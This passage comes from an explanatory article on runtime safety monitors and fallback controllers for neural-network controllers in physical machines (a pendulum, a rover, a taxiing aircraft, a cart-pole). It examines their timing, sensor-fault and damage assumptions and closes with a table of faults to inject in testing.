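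The monitor calculates an "instability index", xᵀPx, from the angles and angular speeds of the arm and pole. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and back to the network when it falls below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distance to the edge.

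Both controllers run on one circuit board, but a program called a hypervisor divides the board into two isolated domains. The network runs under Linux in one domain, with three processor cores. The monitor and the fallback run in the other, with one core and an operating system designed to meet deadlines. Only this safe domain can access the sensors and the motor. If Linux stalls or crashes, the monitor and the fallback should therefore keep running. (Three of the researchers report financial ties to Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor.)

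The monitor also checks whether the network has delivered a new output. If the latest one is stale, Linux has missed its deadline, and the monitor can switch to the fallback even if the pendulum is still close to balance.

In 10,000 measurements, the full trip from the safe domain through the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The slowest trip left only 24 µs of the 4 ms period, or 0.6%. Within the safe domain, the longest times for reading the sensors, exchanging messages, calculating the index and choosing a controller added up to less than 13 µs.

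The slowest possible trip may be slower than the slowest one measured. At one trip per period, 10,000 trips take just 40 s. If the trips were independent, the results would still be compatible with a late output in up to 0.03% of periods, or about one every 13 s. The monitor can respond to a late output by switching to the fallback, which would reduce the network's time in control but not the pendulum's safety, as long as the safe domain itself stays on schedule.

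Nesti and colleagues report no run in which they deliberately delayed the network, so their results don't show how well the stale-output check works. They tested the switch by physically pushing the pendulum. In the run they plot, the network responded to a strong push by driving the pendulum towards instability. The fallback took over, brought the pole back near balance and returned control to the network. This shows that the whole chain can work on real hardware, but a single plotted run doesn't give a success rate or show how hard a push the fallback can handle.

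### The prediction they left out

The pendulum's monitor checks only the current state and doesn't predict the state that the next command would lead to. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires this one-step prediction.

The paper leaves out the prediction because time and computing power were limited, the estimated region is much smaller than the real one, and the problem never occurred in the experiments. The second reason is the strongest, because the gap between the two regions can act as a margin, like the extra metre in the car's threshold. But the paper doesn't compare that gap with how far the state could move in 4 ms under the worst possible command. The computing limit is less convincing, since calculating the index took under 0.4 µs, although the paper gives no time for a prediction. Switching at an index of, say, 0.8 would take less computation than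 a prediction and would keep part of the region in reserve.

To check the region, Nesti and colleagues simulated the fallback from points around its edge and varied the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered from every point they sampled, which suggests that small errors in quantities such as mass or length don't invalidate the region. The simulations didn't test larger changes or effects that the model omits. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, unmodelled wheel slip and motor delay were enough to make the one-step prediction fail. Nesti and colleagues note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

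The simulations also started on the edge of the region, but a monitor that doesn't predict ahead may switch when the state is already slightly outside it. A more relevant check would apply the worst possible command for one more period before starting the fallback.

### A rover in a corridor

The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20 m corridor with two turns. Its learned controller, a neural network, drove it at up to 1 m/s. The monitor used distances from a laser scanner that produced a scan every 100 ms, so the deadline was much looser than on the pendulum. In 3,000 measurements, the complete cycle consistently met the 100 ms deadline.

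The rover's monitor uses three zones, based on the distance to obstacles ahead and to the sides, in place of a formula for the recoverable region. In the outer zone the fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the middle zone to 1 m/s. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person has to approve the restart. Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

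In a test of the front zones, the rover drove towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s and stopped in time. In an ordinary run, the network drove the rover to the end of the corridor without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. At 1 m/s, the rover travels at most 10 cm in that time and then needs its braking distance to stop.

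The last test doubled the network's commands, so the network could request up to 2 m/s. It had never driven that fast and began to weave. The zones limited its speed in the turns and for part of the straight, and the rover again reached the end without a safety stop.

This test went beyond what the side zones were designed for. Nesti and colleagues had made those zones smaller than the worst case required, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They justified the smaller zones by noting that the network's top speed was 1 m/s. One successful run at 2 m/s is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the side zones at that speed.

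The rover tests produced no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they didn't include any injected sensor faults. A false reading close to the rover would cause a needless stop. If the scanner reported an obstacle as further away than it was, the monitor might not stop the rover. The paper recommends a separate check on the sensors for such faults.

### Planning for a camera that fails

One way to handle bad measurements is to use a fallback that doesn't need them. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) developed an early version in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, for machines that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

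At every step, their controller makes a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that uses only simpler measurements. The fallback plan ends in a state that the machine can keep safe without the camera, such as being on the ground, for a drone. Both plans begin with the same command, so if the camera fails after that command, the rest of the fallback plan still works.

Planning the fallback in advance changes how the machine behaves before anything fails. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road where it must not land. It stayed within reach of a landing place on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after the camera failed came down on the road. The simulation gave both drones the exact time of the camera failure.

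A real monitor has to detect the failure itself. Sinha and colleagues tested one on a simulated taxiing aircraft that used a neural network to estimate its heading and distance from the centre line. They trained this network on 40,000 images of clear mornings, then tested the system in rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used a second network to reconstruct each camera image, since a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop.

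They defined a perception failure as an error of more than 7° in heading or 1.3 m in position. They then set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration on 100 runs, using only the first failure in each. If n of the calibration runs contain a failure, the probability of missing a failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1)

where δ is a setting that the designer chooses. To keep the total at 5%, the designer needs at least 20 calibration runs with a failure. The limit also assumes that the weather in operation follows the same pattern as the weather in the calibration runs.

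In 900 test runs, the rate of missed failures stayed within the limit at every setting. With a limit of 5%, the monitor almost never raised an alarm in a run without a perception failure. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft always stayed within the allowed 6 m of the centre line. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over would have ended in a violation without it. Up to a fifth of the interventions were therefore unnecessary, even though nearly every alarm correctly signalled a perception failure. As in the tests by Guerin and colleagues, a perception error doesn't always lead to an accident.

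The aircraft also stays stopped after an intervention, because the monitor cannot return control when the weather clears. The calibration covers only the first failure in a run, so it gives no basis for deciding when to trust the camera again.

Sinha and colleagues' method also relies on trustworthy measurements, because it assumes that the fallback's own measurements are always accurate. For the taxiing aircraft, the fallback needs only the speed, which is much easier to measure than the aircraft's position on a runway in the rain. A tester would still have to find out what happens if the speed reading is wrong.

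### Deciding from corrupted measurements

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) derives the conditions under which a monitor can still apply its switching rule when nobody knows in advance which measurements will be wrong. It applies them to a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells.

The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, not its complete state. Suppose the example car has two distance sensors, one of which may be wrong, and they read 20 m and 9 m. The monitor can't determine whether the car has to brake. With a third sensor, and still at most one wrong, it can use the two readings that agree. In general, if up to q measurements may be wrong, the measurements left after removing any 2q of them must be enough to determine which side of the boundary the system is on. If designers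 know that certain measurements cannot be corrupted, and those are enough on their own, any number of the others can be wrong.

When there is too little redundancy, the monitor can still protect the system by checking every state that fits the measurements and switching if any of them is past the threshold. With readings of 20 m and 9 m, the car would brake. This monitor never misses a necessary switch as long as the true state is among those it checks. However, it may also switch when the system is safe, and if the measurements stay ambiguous, the fallback may stay in control indefinitely.

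Al-Eryani also gives a condition for avoiding these needless switches when the measurements are noisy. Let τ₀ be the level of danger up to which the learned controller should be free to operate, τ the level at which the monitor switches, and D the largest difference in danger between two states that fit the same measurements. The cautious monitor makes no needless switch below τ₀ if

D ≤ τ − τ₀

In the paper's example, τ₀ is 0.20 and τ is 0.30, so D can be at most 0.10. D was 0.07 at one noise level and 0.22 with about three times as much noise, at which point needless switches became possible. These figures come from a small linear model of a nonlinear network, so the conditions are more useful than the numbers.

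In another simulation, the measurements were correct and the monitor switched as it should, but the fallback could not handle the extra demand in one cell. It kept the network within its safety limits with two additional sessions per period, but not with five. A test that scored only the monitor's decisions would have counted the five-session case as a success.

### Damage that shrinks the recoverable region

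A fallback can also become too weak when the machine changes. The recoverable region is calculated for a particular machine, and damage can move the region's boundary without changing the monitor's software. Worn brakes do this to the example car.

Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex for a class of such changes. They describe the machine by

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t)

where x is the state, u is the command, A and B describe the known dynamics, and f contains everything the model doesn't explain. Damage changes f. In one of their examples, a damaged wheel increases the friction on a cart that balances a pole.

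RSimplex switches to the fallback under either of two rules. The first is the usual one, which applies when the state is about to leave the safe region. The second uses an "uncertainty monitor", which compares the machine's actual motion with the motion the model predicts for the given command. If the unexplained part is larger than normal, the fallback takes over even when the state is well inside the safe region. The monitor works whether or not the learned controller's commands are sensible. In a simulation where the cart received random commands, it detected a sudden increase in friction almost at once.

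The fallback uses the same estimate to counteract the disturbance, but only partly, so the machine may deviate from its ideal path by up to a distance ε. Wang and colleagues therefore start with the region that is safe for the undamaged machine and remove all states within ε of its edge. If the fallback takes over inside the smaller region, the deviation cannot carry the machine out of the larger one. Allowing for more severe damage increases ε and makes the monitor switch earlier. If ε is too large, no safe region is left.

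In a detection test on a simulated aircraft, a disturbance tripled in size and began to oscillate 12 times as fast. The monitor detected the change within 0.2 s in 99.9% of 5,000 simulations with different starting states and failure times. The fallback was switched off, so the result doesn't show whether 0.2 s is soon enough to recover. In a separate run with a pole balanced on a cart, this time with the fallback switched on, the pole wobbled briefly after the friction increased but stayed within its limits and returned to balance.

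RSimplex's proof requires known upper limits on the unexplained effects, including those after damage, and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that the sensors and actuators work and that the monitor and fallback contain no software errors. A wheel with more friction fits these assumptions, but worn brakes don't because they change the effect of the command itself. RSimplex would therefore need an extension before its guarantee applied to the example car.

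### Faults to add to the tests

The three assumptions call for faults outside the learned controller, or in the connection between it and the monitor:

| What may fail | Fault to inject | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delay the learned controller's output past its deadline | Does the monitor notice and switch? |
| Timing | Deliver a new output based on an old measurement | Does the monitor accept it as current? |
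| Timing | Make the monitor skip one or more decisions | How many can the safety margin absorb? |
| Measurements | Shift, freeze or cut off a sensor that the monitor uses | How many interventions are missed or needless? |
| Measurements | Make two sensors disagree | How long does the fallback stay in control? |
| Measurements | Corrupt a measurement that the fallback needs | Can the machine still reach a safe state? |
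| Fallback | Change the machine's mass, friction or braking strength | How large a change makes recovery fail? |
| Fallback | Delay the fallback or prevent it from starting | Does anything else stop the machine? |
| Fallback | Increase the outside disturbance | How much can the fallback handle? |

Most faults in the monitor's measurements, timing or fallback do no visible harm while the learned controller behaves well, because the machine doesn't need the fallback. Testers therefore have to combine them with a fault in the learned controller. They should run each scenario with neither fault, with each fault alone and with both. Runs with only the monitor fault reveal needless interventions, and runs with both faults reveal missed ones.

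Parts shared by several components deserve the most attention. The pendulum's network, monitor and fallback all use the same angle sensors. One wrong angle could distort the network's command, the instability index and the fallback's correction at the same time, and separate processor domains would not prevent this.

Testers should also raise each fault to the limit the design allows for, and then beyond it. With the 15.5 m threshold, the example car should still stop in time when, in the same run, its sensor reads 1 m too long, its monitor skips a decision and its brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The tester has to time this run so that the car crosses the threshold just after a decision. Otherwise up to a metre of the margin goes unused, and the car may stop in time even if one allowance is too small.
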